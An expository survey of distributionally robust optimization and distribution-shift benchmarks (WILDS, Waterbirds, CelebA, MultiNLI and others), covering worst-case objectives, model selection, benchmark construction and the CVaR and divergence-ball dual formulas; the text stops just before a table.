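# Distributionally robust optimization on distribution-shift and domain-adaptation benchmarks

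## Distribution shift and the worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a statistical or machine-learning model to perform acceptably on data unlike its training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. DRO instead minimizes the worst-case loss over a chosen set of data distributions. The idea predates modern machine learning. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, count a 1958 formulation by Scarf among the early ones.

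A distribution gives the probability of every pair of an input X and a label Y, such as a patient's record and whether the patient develops sepsis. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis model from the software company Epic, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that was much less accurate in practice than Epic claimed. Researchers build distribution-shift benchmarks because of failures like this. These benchmarks are public datasets whose test data differ from the training data in a known way.

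On such benchmarks, developers fit a model to a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and score the chosen version on a test set. In the textbook case, all three sets come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, the test set comes from a different distribution than the training set, and the validation set may come from either distribution or from a third. In-distribution performance is performance on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution performance is performance on the shifted test data.

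### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is given that input. An X-shift, also known as covariate shift, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), while a Y|X-shift changes P(Y|X).

Cai and colleagues illustrate both shifts with a model trained on West Virginia census records to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people with the demographic profiles for which the model was already less accurate in West Virginia, which would be an X-shift. Or people with the same profile may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other, which would be a Y|X-shift. An analyst can address the X-shift by giving more weight to the West Virginia records that resemble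 Maryland's population, or by surveying people with profiles that West Virginia lacks. The Y|X-shift may require new labelled data from Maryland, or additional inputs that make the relation between inputs and employment stable across the two states.

Real shifts mix the two, so Cai and colleagues split the rise in loss between them. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under each. Let S be a distribution over inputs that concentrates on those common in both places. Then

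$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle term measures the Y|X-shift, because it changes only the relation of label to input and keeps the inputs fixed. In the two outer terms, only the inputs change. The comparison has to go through S because we cannot learn from the data how the relation differs at an input that occurs in only one of the states.

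The type of shift limits what any training method can achieve. Under an X-shift, the best prediction for a given input is the same in both distributions, so a flexible enough model can serve both. Under a Y|X-shift, the best predictions for the same input differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that a model may then have to do worse on one distribution to do well on another. They expect this problem more in tables than in images. People label a photograph from what it shows, so the relation between image and label rarely changes, whereas health records may omit the habits and living conditions that affect disease.

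### What the learner sees of the test data

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the test distribution is available during training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from practical applications, describe the possibilities with one notation. The data come from domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, and each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d. Training and test data mix the same list of domains with different weights q:

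$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

A weight of zero means the domain is absent. In subpopulation shift, every domain with a positive test weight also has a positive training weight, and only the proportions change. In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap. Unsupervised domain adaptation adds unlabelled inputs from the target domain to the labelled source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) stress in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this access to target inputs distinguishes it from domain generalization.

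| Setting | What the learner sees of the test domains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | Labelled examples, possibly few | Online comments about demographic groups that are rare in the training data |
| Domain generalization | Nothing | Tissue slides from a hospital absent from training |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Inputs without labels | The same hospital, with unlabelled slides available in advance |

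*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) keeps the unlabelled target examples separate from the examples used for scoring. Some datasets fit more than one setting. One collection of satellite images tests models on later years than they were trained on, which is domain generalization, and also compares regions that occur in both the training and test sets, which is subpopulation shift.

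These settings can involve X-shift alone or Y|X-shift as well. If P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, changing the domain weights changes only the distribution of inputs. If P(Y|X) differs between domains and the input does not determine the domain, changing the weights also changes the mixture's P(Y|X).

Researchers call the subsets groups when they define them by an attribute, usually combined with the class label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, into groups by hair colour (the label) and gender (the attribute). Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so a model can do well on average by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. The correlation between being male and having dark hair is spurious, meaning that it holds in training but fails in some test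 group, here the blond men.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write θ for the parameters of the model and ℓ for the loss on one example. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), and DRO then solve

$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\quad \min_\theta\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

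The set 𝒬 is the ambiguity set (many papers write "uncertainty set"), and it contains the distributions against which the developer wants protection. The formula describes a game in which the developer picks a model and an opponent then picks the distribution in 𝒬 that gives that model the highest expected loss. The expected test loss is guaranteed to be at most this worst-case loss only if the real test distribution lies in 𝒬. If 𝒬 is very large, however, the developer gives up accuracy to guard against distributions that will never occur.

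A common choice of uncertainty set is a ball of all distributions within distance δ of the training data. At δ = 0 only the training data remain, and DRO reduces to ERM. For one family of distances, the φ-divergences, Blanchet and colleagues describe an opponent that can reweight the training examples by a limited amount, making hard examples count for more, but cannot add new ones. CVaR-DRO similarly minimizes the average loss over the fixed fraction of examples with the highest loss, and it needs no group labels. For many of these sets, the inner maximum has a dual formula that can be minimized directly.

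DRO and classical robust statistics have different aims, despite sharing the word "robust". Robust statistics assumes that errors contaminated the sample before analysis and tries to undo their influence, whereas DRO assumes that the sample is sound and that the data distribution will change afterwards. DRO may put extra weight on strange, high-loss records that a robust statistician would discount, so mislabelled examples can be particularly harmful to DRO.

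Group DRO builds its ambiguity set from labelled groups. With m groups it admits every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The worst of these mixtures needs only a single group. If R_g is the model's expected loss on group g, its expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g$, a weighted average of the group losses, and no weighted average can exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that maximum. (In the language of linear programming, a linear function on the simplex of weights attains its optimum at a corner.) Several mixtures can tie if groups tie, but one of them is always a single group. The objective therefore becomes

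$$\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

and an algorithm can pursue it by moving weight during training towards the groups with high loss.

Suppose that two groups hold 95% and 5% of the data and that a developer must choose between two models.

| | Error on the large group | Error on the small group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
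| Model A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 10% |

The average error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9% for A and 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25% for B, so ERM, which minimizes average error, selects A. Group DRO minimizes worst-group error and selects B, whose worst-group error is 10%, compared with 40% for A. The better choice depends on the small group's share of the test data, w. The errors are 2 + 38w per cent for A and 5 + 5w per cent for B, which are equal at w = 1/11, or about 9%. If a developer is sure that the share will stay below 9%, A is the better choice. Group DRO still selects B because its ambiguity set includes a test population made up entirely of the small group, and this protection adds 1.35 percentage points to the average error.

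The argument concerns the expected loss on groups in the training data. A new hospital is generally not a mixture of the old ones, so in domain generalization the test distribution usually lies outside the ambiguity set and the guarantee does not apply. Large neural networks can also fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and makes the same model optimal for both the average and worst-case objectives.

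### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark combines data, a metric, a rule for model selection, and a split into training, validation and test sets. Changing any of these can change which method performs best.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and Group DRO through the same procedure on seven image datasets, treating each training domain as a group. When they tuned both methods on the test domain, Group DRO reached 61.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5% on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label differently in each domain. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and other styles, Group DRO reached 34.0% and ERM 41.6%.

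The split between training and test data determines how large the shift is. If the test set in the two-model example held equal numbers from both groups, average error would be 21% for A and 7.5% for B, so B, not A, would have the lower average. In the satellite images, Koh and colleagues found the gap between world regions only when the test images also came from later years. With a split by region alone, a worst-group method would have had little gap to reduce.

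A model may score low on shifted test data because of the shift or because the data are harder for any model. In wheat detection, the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America, and a difference in how densely the wheat grows could alone make one continent's images harder. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on images from both continents and tested both models on North American images. The second model scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on European images, so the shift accounts for a loss of about 14 points.

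The usual metric for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Using it instead of average accuracy can reverse the ranking of two methods. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues measured average accuracy on CelebA of 95.8% for ERM and 93.5% for Group DRO, but worst-group accuracy of 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier, because it is computed from fewer examples. For ERM on the online comments in WILDS, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 3.6 points for the worst group and 0.1 for the average, so a two-point lead on the worst group may be luck. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Change is Hard* that improving worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct).

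Model selection uses a score on validation data to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for model selection. The first uses validation examples from the training domains. The second withholds each training domain in turn and averages the scores on the withheld domains. The third uses validation data from the test domain. On Colored MNIST, they compared ERM and Group DRO with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

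| Source of validation data | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Each training domain withheld in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

The three methods score about the same when models are selected using validation data from the training domains. IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points when models are selected using the test domain, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on that domain and ruled out early stopping. They do not consider selection on the test domain a valid benchmark, because that domain would be unavailable in a real deployment. They also consider a domain generalization method incomplete until its inventors say how to tune it.

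The same issue arises with group labels under subpopulation shift. A method that trains without group labels still depends on them if its developers choose the final model by worst-group accuracy on a group-labeled validation set. Yang and colleagues found that the successful methods in their comparison relied on group information for model selection.

Researchers also disagree about the best validation data when the test domains are new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better test results by validating on the training domains than by withholding domains for validation. Koh and colleagues validated on domains that belong to neither the training nor the test set, such as a third set of cameras, and found that this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. They suggest that the results may differ because their datasets have many domains, while the earlier ones have a few that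 can be as different as cartoons and photographs.

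## Where the benchmark data come from

The number of domains in a benchmark and how much they differ depend on how researchers made the shift. They have edited images, divided existing datasets into groups, combined image collections, and split field data by the hospital, camera or user that produced each example. Editing gives researchers the most control over the shift, but field data give the best reason to expect a similar shift in practice.

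### Edited images

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test whether a model recognizes a bird or only the scenery behind it. They started from two collections that other researchers had made for different purposes. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (2011) supplied photographs with species labels and an outline of each bird. Places (2017), a database for scene recognition, supplied the backgrounds. The construction has four steps:

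1. Merge the species into two classes. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, are waterbirds. All other species are landbirds.
2. Cut each bird out of its photograph along the outline.
3. Paste the bird onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest).
4. In the training set, put 95% of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other one. In the validation and test sets, put half of each class on each background.

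The 4,795 training images then fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | about 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | about 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues report the total number of images and the size of the smallest group, and Yang and colleagues report the size of the largest. The other two counts follow from the 95% rule. If the 3,498 landbirds on land are 95% of all landbirds, there are about 3,682 landbirds, so 184 are on water. The remaining 1,057 images must be waterbirds on water.

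A model that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the training images but only half of the test images, and would misclassify every bird in two of the four groups.

The even split in the test set makes the rare groups large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues could create this split only for Waterbirds, because they generated its images. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set, so landbirds on land get 73% of the weight. The even split in the validation set provides more examples from the rare groups than most developers could expect to have. A validation set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for worst-group accuracy would then be noisier.

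When a benchmark's shift is created by editing images, other researchers can vary it. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) made a variant of Waterbirds called Citybirds, with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. They also made versions of Waterbirds with stronger and weaker correlations between bird type and background.

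Colored MNIST applies the same idea to handwritten digits, with colour in the role of the background. Bell and colleagues point out that a model given the digits in greyscale cannot use the correlation, so the shift depends on the model as well as the data. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. The Backgrounds Challenge uses nine classes from ImageNet, with the position of each object marked so that the backgrounds can be removed or swapped. Yang and colleagues train on the original pictures and test on those with swapped backgrounds.

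Because an edit changes one thing at a time, a drop in accuracy has a known cause. Some findings from edited images also carry over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on naturally blurry photographs. But they also cite evidence that models able to withstand image corruptions can still fail on a different dataset, and that one method improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A good score on edited images therefore shows resistance to that edit, and broader claims require other data.

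### Existing datasets divided into groups

A team led by Ziwei Liu published the CelebA face images in 2015 for research on recognizing facial attributes, with annotations for hair colour, gender, glasses and more. Sagawa and colleagues reused the images and the official split, and defined their groups from the existing annotations for hair colour and gender. The correlation between these two attributes was already present in the photographs, and nobody chose its strength.

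They also grouped the same faces a second way, to see what happens when a developer does not know the exact attribute. They replaced gender with a related annotation, wearing lipstick, and added annotations for glasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and the two-valued label give 2⁶ = 64 groups instead of the original four.

MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs that Williams and colleagues published in 2018 to test language understanding. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers found that in crowdsourced data of this kind, contradictions often contain a negation word, so a model can guess "contradiction" without comparing the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues used this flaw to make a benchmark, dividing the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contains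 "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailed sentences with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues also had to change the split. The official test set is scored through an online leaderboard that does not report accuracy by group, and about 90% of the data is reserved for training. To make the rare groups large enough to measure, they merged and shuffled the public parts, then used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Scores on this version are therefore not comparable with those on the original leaderboard. The word list used to define the groups also omits "not", so a sentence negated with "not" is wrongly counted as having no negation.

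MetaShift (Liang and Zou, 2022) is a method for assembling image datasets from Visual Genome, an annotated photo collection. Yang and colleagues use its cats and dogs dataset, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. The imbalance is milder than in Waterbirds, as the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images (196 of 2,276), compared with 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

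The medical benchmarks come from hospital archives. MIMIC-CXR has more than 300,000 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert has more than 200,000 from Stanford University's medical center. Yang and colleagues used both for the same task, deciding whether an X-ray shows any disease. They formed 12 groups by combining three categories of race, two of gender and two labels. For MIMICNotes, they followed earlier work that uses notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether the patient will die, and they used gender as the attribute.

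Puli and colleagues (2021) used the two X-ray archives to build a different benchmark, CXRMultisite. They sampled the images so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from the Boston archive and 90% of the healthy patients came from the Stanford one. A model can then predict pneumonia by recognizing the hospital. Yang and colleagues call the dataset semi-synthetic because it uses real X-rays with an artificial correlation. It is also the most imbalanced dataset in Yang and colleagues' collection, with 88.5% of the 338,134 training images in one group and only 574 in the smallest. The benchmark imitates a real failure. Bell and colleagues cite X-ray classifiers that relied on features of the scanner and did poorly at new hospitals.

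### Image collections combined as domains

Researchers who study domain generalization and domain adaptation often treat each image collection, or each style of picture, as a domain. The same object classes appear in every domain.

| Benchmark | Domains |
|---|---|
| Office-31 | Product photos from Amazon, webcam pictures, pictures from a digital SLR camera |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product photos, everyday photos |
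| PACS | Photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | Four older photo datasets: PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera traps at different locations |
| VisDA | Computer renderings of 3D models, real photos |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches |

VLCS takes all its pictures from four existing datasets, which different teams built for object and scene recognition, and keeps only the classes that all four share. Office-31 (Saenko and colleagues, 2010) is the oldest benchmark in the table. Koh and colleagues say that distribution-shift datasets of its generation are now used less, partly because they are much smaller than modern ones.

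Many things change at once in these benchmarks. A cartoon dog differs from a photographed dog in outline, texture, colour and background, so one cannot tell from an error on cartoons which difference caused it, as one could with Waterbirds. Koh and colleagues also doubt that a developer would often train on cartoons and deploy on photographs. VisDA has a clearer practical use, because labels come automatically with renderings but not with real photographs. TerraIncognita could equally be classed with the field data, since its domains are places where ecologists set up cameras.

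NICO++ was designed for domain generalization and contains images of 60 object classes in six contexts, including autumn, dim light, grass and water. Yang and colleagues adapted it to test subpopulation shift by leaving every pair of class and context with fewer than 75 images out of the training set. Those pairs appear only in validation and testing, so a model may have seen the class and the context in training but never together.

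### Field data and the selection of WILDS

Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS because they considered edited images and mixtures of styles a poor guide to the shifts that deployed systems meet. They worked with specialists in each field, who had collected most of the data for their own research, and applied three criteria:

- **Performance drop.** The shift must substantially reduce accuracy compared with testing on the training distribution.
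- **Relevance.** The split and the metric must match a real problem in the application.
- **Leverage.** The training data must contain several domains, with labels that say which is which. With data from a single hospital, no method could learn which differences between hospitals to ignore.

Ten datasets met all three.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photo | 323 camera traps | 203,029 |
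| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image | 5 hospitals | 455,954 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | 51 experimental batches | 125,510 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 tests on a molecule | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 437,929 |
| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads | 47 imaging sessions | 6,515 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | 16 demographic groups | 448,000 |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | 16 years × 5 regions | 523,846 |
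| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from a satellite image | 23 countries × urban or rural | 19,669 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Thousands of reviewers | 539,502 |
| Py150 | Next token in a program | 8,421 code repositories | 150,000 |

A scaffold is a cluster of molecules with a similar structure, and a token is a short piece of program text. Version 2.0 of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged.

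Koh and colleagues took OGB-MolPCBA directly from an existing benchmark and substantially modified most of the other datasets, including Camelyon17. Bandi and colleagues released the original Camelyon17 in 2018 as a challenge to determine the stage of a patient's breast cancer from slides of lymph nodes. Its training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals, so it had no shift between hospitals. Pathologists had marked tumours on only 50 of its 1,000 slides, ten per hospital. Koh and colleagues cut these 50 into small patches, labelled each by whether its centre contained tumour, and balanced the two classes. They used three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and the fifth for testing.

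They chose the fifth hospital as the test hospital because its slides looked the most different from the rest, and they warn that this choice can greatly affect the score. The variation between hospitals is natural, but the size of the shift in the benchmark depends partly on which hospital they chose. All 455,954 patches come from those 50 slides, so they provide less independent data than their number suggests.

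The iWildCam photographs come from camera traps that the Wildlife Conservation Society operates in several countries. A 2020 competition had already separated training and test cameras, but its organizers kept the test labels secret for later use, so Koh and colleagues made a new split from the competition's training data. They kept all pictures from one burst together, because near-identical frames in the training and test sets would make the test too easy. The competition used average accuracy, which common species dominate. WILDS instead averages the F1 score over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score combines precision with the share of a species' images that the model finds. Some labels are wrong because some ecologists label a whole burst with one species even when the animal has left the frame.

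Py150 began in 2016 as 150,000 Python files, split into training and test sets without regard to the project they came from. Another team later turned it into a code-completion task that scored predictions of every token. Koh and colleagues put different projects in the training and test sets. They scored only predictions of class and method names, because studies had found that programmers mostly use completion for those and rarely for punctuation. They also found that their model's pretraining data overlapped with Py150, so they assigned every overlapping project to the training set.

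RxRx1 differs from the others because its makers tried to prevent the shift. The company Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times in its laboratory in Salt Lake City, treating human cells with molecules that suppress particular genes. Temperature, humidity and the concentration of chemicals still varied between batches, and these small differences, which biologists call batch effects, change how the cells look under the microscope. Koh and colleagues included three of the six image channels to keep the dataset small.

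### Datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also tested datasets that they rejected, mostly because the shift did little harm. One was BDD100K, which contains driving scenes from tens of thousands of drivers. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object appear in an image. Accuracy was 87.9% on held-out images from New York, where the training data came from, and 86.9% on images from California. When they trained on a mix of day and night images and tested without daytime images, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7%. Other researchers had found drops at night on harder tasks with driving images. Koh and colleagues suggest that it is easier to notice tail lights in the dark than to draw an exact box around the car, so the same shift can matter for one task and not for another.

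On Amazon product reviews, training on older years lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points on any later year, compared with training on the later years themselves. Testing on new product categories lowered accuracy little or not at all in most categories, but the drop was larger in a few. On clothing, for example, a model trained on four other categories scored 75.2%, while a model trained on clothing scored 83.0%. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the model's average accuracy was 71.5%, and its accuracy on the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%. Because each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, chance variation alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%.

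Another rejected dataset, New York City police records of pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, had large gaps between groups that did not come from the training proportions. The task is to predict whether the person had a weapon. At a threshold that finds 60% of the weapons, 36.2% of the flagged white pedestrians had one, but only 13.5% of the flagged Black pedestrians did. When Koh and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same number of examples, all from stops of Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%. They therefore judged Group DRO unlikely to help and did not run it. The recorded features may predict less well for some groups, in which case reweighting would not fix the problem and a developer would need better features.

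The genomics candidate, ENCODE, did show large drops in performance. The task is to predict where a protein binds to DNA in a type of cell absent from training. For the protein MAX, average precision (a score that rewards ranking true binding sites first) was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver cells. But liver data are noisier, and even a model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so much of the gap came from harder data. Validation and test results were also negatively correlated across repeated runs, so choosing the run with the best validation score would tend to pick one that did poorly on the test cells. Koh and colleagues left ENCODE out because they could not measure the effect of the shift reliably.

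This screening makes WILDS useful for comparing methods, since each dataset leaves room for improvement. But it selects for shifts that hurt the performance of models trained in the ordinary way, so we cannot estimate from the ten included datasets how often a new hospital, year or city seriously reduces performance in practice. The rejected datasets suggest that it often does not.

### The same data in several benchmarks

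The CivilComments benchmark has changed a lot while keeping its name. Its comments come from Civil Comments, a platform for discussing online articles. Google's Conversation AI team developed the dataset, and at least ten crowdworkers judged the toxicity of each comment. Crowdworkers also marked which identities, such as female, Muslim or gay, a comment mentions. A public competition scored models by a weighted combination of measures of how well they rank toxic comments above harmless ones, both overall and among comments mentioning each identity.

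For WILDS, Koh and colleagues merged five identities into LGBTQ and five others into "other religions", and dropped psychiatric or mental illness for lack of data. They also added a fixed validation set and tripled the size of the test set. After talking to the dataset's makers, they replaced the competition score with worst-group accuracy, partly because the ranking measures assume that a moderator can set a different threshold for each identity.

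Eight identities and two labels give 16 test groups. The split by label matters because a model could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group. Group DRO normally needs groups that don't overlap, so Koh and colleagues had to choose different groups for training. They tried two groups (toxic or not), four (toxicity combined with whether the comment mentions Black people), and 2⁹ = 512 (every combination of the label and the eight identities).

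Yang and colleagues say their version uses the standard WILDS splits, but its training set has 148,304 comments, while the WILDS training set has 269,038. The sizes of the 16 overlapping groups in the WILDS test set add up to 71,854, exactly the size of Yang and colleagues' test set. Their version therefore appears to include a comment once for every identity it mentions and to leave out comments that mention none. If so, average accuracy is measured over different populations in the two versions, even though the underlying comments are the same.

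The repetition matters when someone counts the benchmarks on which a method succeeds. Yang and colleagues use 12 datasets, but two of these (Living17, which tests on unseen subtypes of animals, and the one with swapped backgrounds) draw on ImageNet, and CXRMultisite reuses the images of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The 12 datasets therefore come from ten separate pools of examples. The overlap between papers is larger. Sagawa and colleagues use three datasets, Yang and colleagues use those three and nine more, and Bell and colleagues set out to assess the validity of eight existing benchmarks, all from Yang and colleagues' collection. These counts add up to 23, but they cover only 12 different datasets.

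Reused data can still provide new information. CheXpert with groups by race and gender poses a different problem from CXRMultisite, where the diagnosis can be predicted from the hospital. In Amazon reviews, the shift between users hurt performance enough to be included in WILDS, but the shift between years did not. However, versions of one dataset share labelling errors and peculiarities in how the data were collected. If crowdworkers misjudged comments about a religion, every version of CivilComments contains those errors, and a method that happens to handle them well will appear to succeed several times.

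### Objections to MultiNLI and CelebA

Bell and colleagues object to the way researchers adapt datasets to purposes their makers did not intend. Their main example is MultiNLI, which Williams and colleagues built to test sentence understanding. It falls short in Bell and colleagues' tests of whether a benchmark measures how well models handle spurious correlations. They blame its adoption for this new purpose rather than the dataset itself, and argue that researchers are unlikely to get a meaningful benchmark by taking whatever data are most convenient.

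Reusing a dataset is a problem, however, only if nobody checked that the new groups and metric fit the new question. CelebA's makers did not design it to study spurious correlations either, yet it does not fail the same tests. Camelyon17 had no shift between training and test hospitals until Koh and colleagues made a new split. There is reason to doubt the fit for MultiNLI. When Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the kind of shift they contain, they listed MultiNLI as having a rare attribute (negation) but not a spurious correlation. The dataset can still be used to test performance on rare groups, but results on it are weak evidence about whether a method removes a shortcut.

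Bell and colleagues object to CelebA on ethical grounds. The benchmark relies on a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph, and on an association between that label and hair colour. They argue that this reinforces views of gender that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and they conclude that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, though they include it in their own experiments.

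CelebA's gender annotation assumes that there are only two genders and that a stranger can read them from a face. A method can treat both categories equally well and still rely on these assumptions, so the complaint about the annotation holds even though the benchmark penalizes models for associating gender with hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues chose CelebA because recognition systems can learn spurious links between a label and a person's gender or ethnicity, and a model scores well on the worst group only if it stops relying on gender to predict hair colour. CelebA is also far larger than Waterbirds and has years of published results for comparison. The same complaint applies to some extent to the X-ray benchmarks, which sort patients into two genders and three races, but those groups are used to check whether a diagnosis is less reliable for some patients, which requires some kind of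 demographic data. Predicting blond hair has no comparable use. CelebA remains necessary for understanding the older literature, but a new study of image shortcuts could use images of birds, or of cats and dogs, and lose mainly the size of the dataset and the comparison with past results.

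## What theory says about DRO methods

The DRO methods tested on these benchmarks differ mainly in their ambiguity sets. These sets contain reweightings of individual training examples in CVaR-DRO and divergence-ball DRO, changes to the examples themselves in Wasserstein DRO, and reweightings of whole groups in Group DRO. A developer cannot train against every distribution in such a set one by one. For the first three methods, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions with a minimization over one or two extra numbers, which gradient descent can optimize together with the model's parameters.

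### CVaR

Let P be the training distribution and r(x,y) the weight that the opponent puts on an example, where 1 is the normal weight. For CVaR at level α, the opponent may choose any non-negative weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. It does the most damage by putting weight 1/α on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss and 0 on the rest. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe the resulting set of distributions as all subpopulations Q that make up at least a fraction α of P, with some other distribution making up the rest.

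The dual formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where (·)₊ turns negative numbers into zero. The argument for it is short. Because the weights average 1, the reweighted loss E[rℓ] equals η + E[r(ℓ − η)] for any number η. No weight exceeds 1/α, so the second term is at most E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on what the opponent can achieve, and the bound is exact when η is the cutoff between the worst fraction α and the rest.

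Suppose five examples have losses 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, and α is 40%. The worst 40% are the last two, which average 8. With η = 6, the formula gives the same value, 6 + (1/0.4) × (4/5) = 8. The average over all five, which ERM minimizes, is 4.4.

The expression inside the minimum is an average over examples, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The level α is the size of the smallest subpopulation the developer wants to protect. CVaR-DRO thus addresses subpopulation shift without group labels.

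### KL and χ² balls

A divergence ball limits how uneven the weights are overall instead of capping each one. The two common choices are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the χ² divergence:

$$\text{KL: } \mathbb{E}_P[r\log r]\le\delta \qquad\qquad \chi^2\text{: } \mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]\le\delta$$

Their duals are

$$\text{KL: } \min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\delta+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\} \qquad\qquad \chi^2\text{: } \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}$$

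Under KL, the opponent's best weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where τ acts as a temperature. A high τ brings the objective close to the average loss, and a low τ brings it close to the single largest loss. The χ² formula follows from the same argument as for CVaR, with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in place of the cap on the weights. Zhou and Liu place χ² and CVaR in one family of divergences with a parameter k, where χ² has k = 2 and CVaR is the limit as k grows.

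The five examples show how the sets differ. Each column gives the share of the total weight that the opponent puts on each example.

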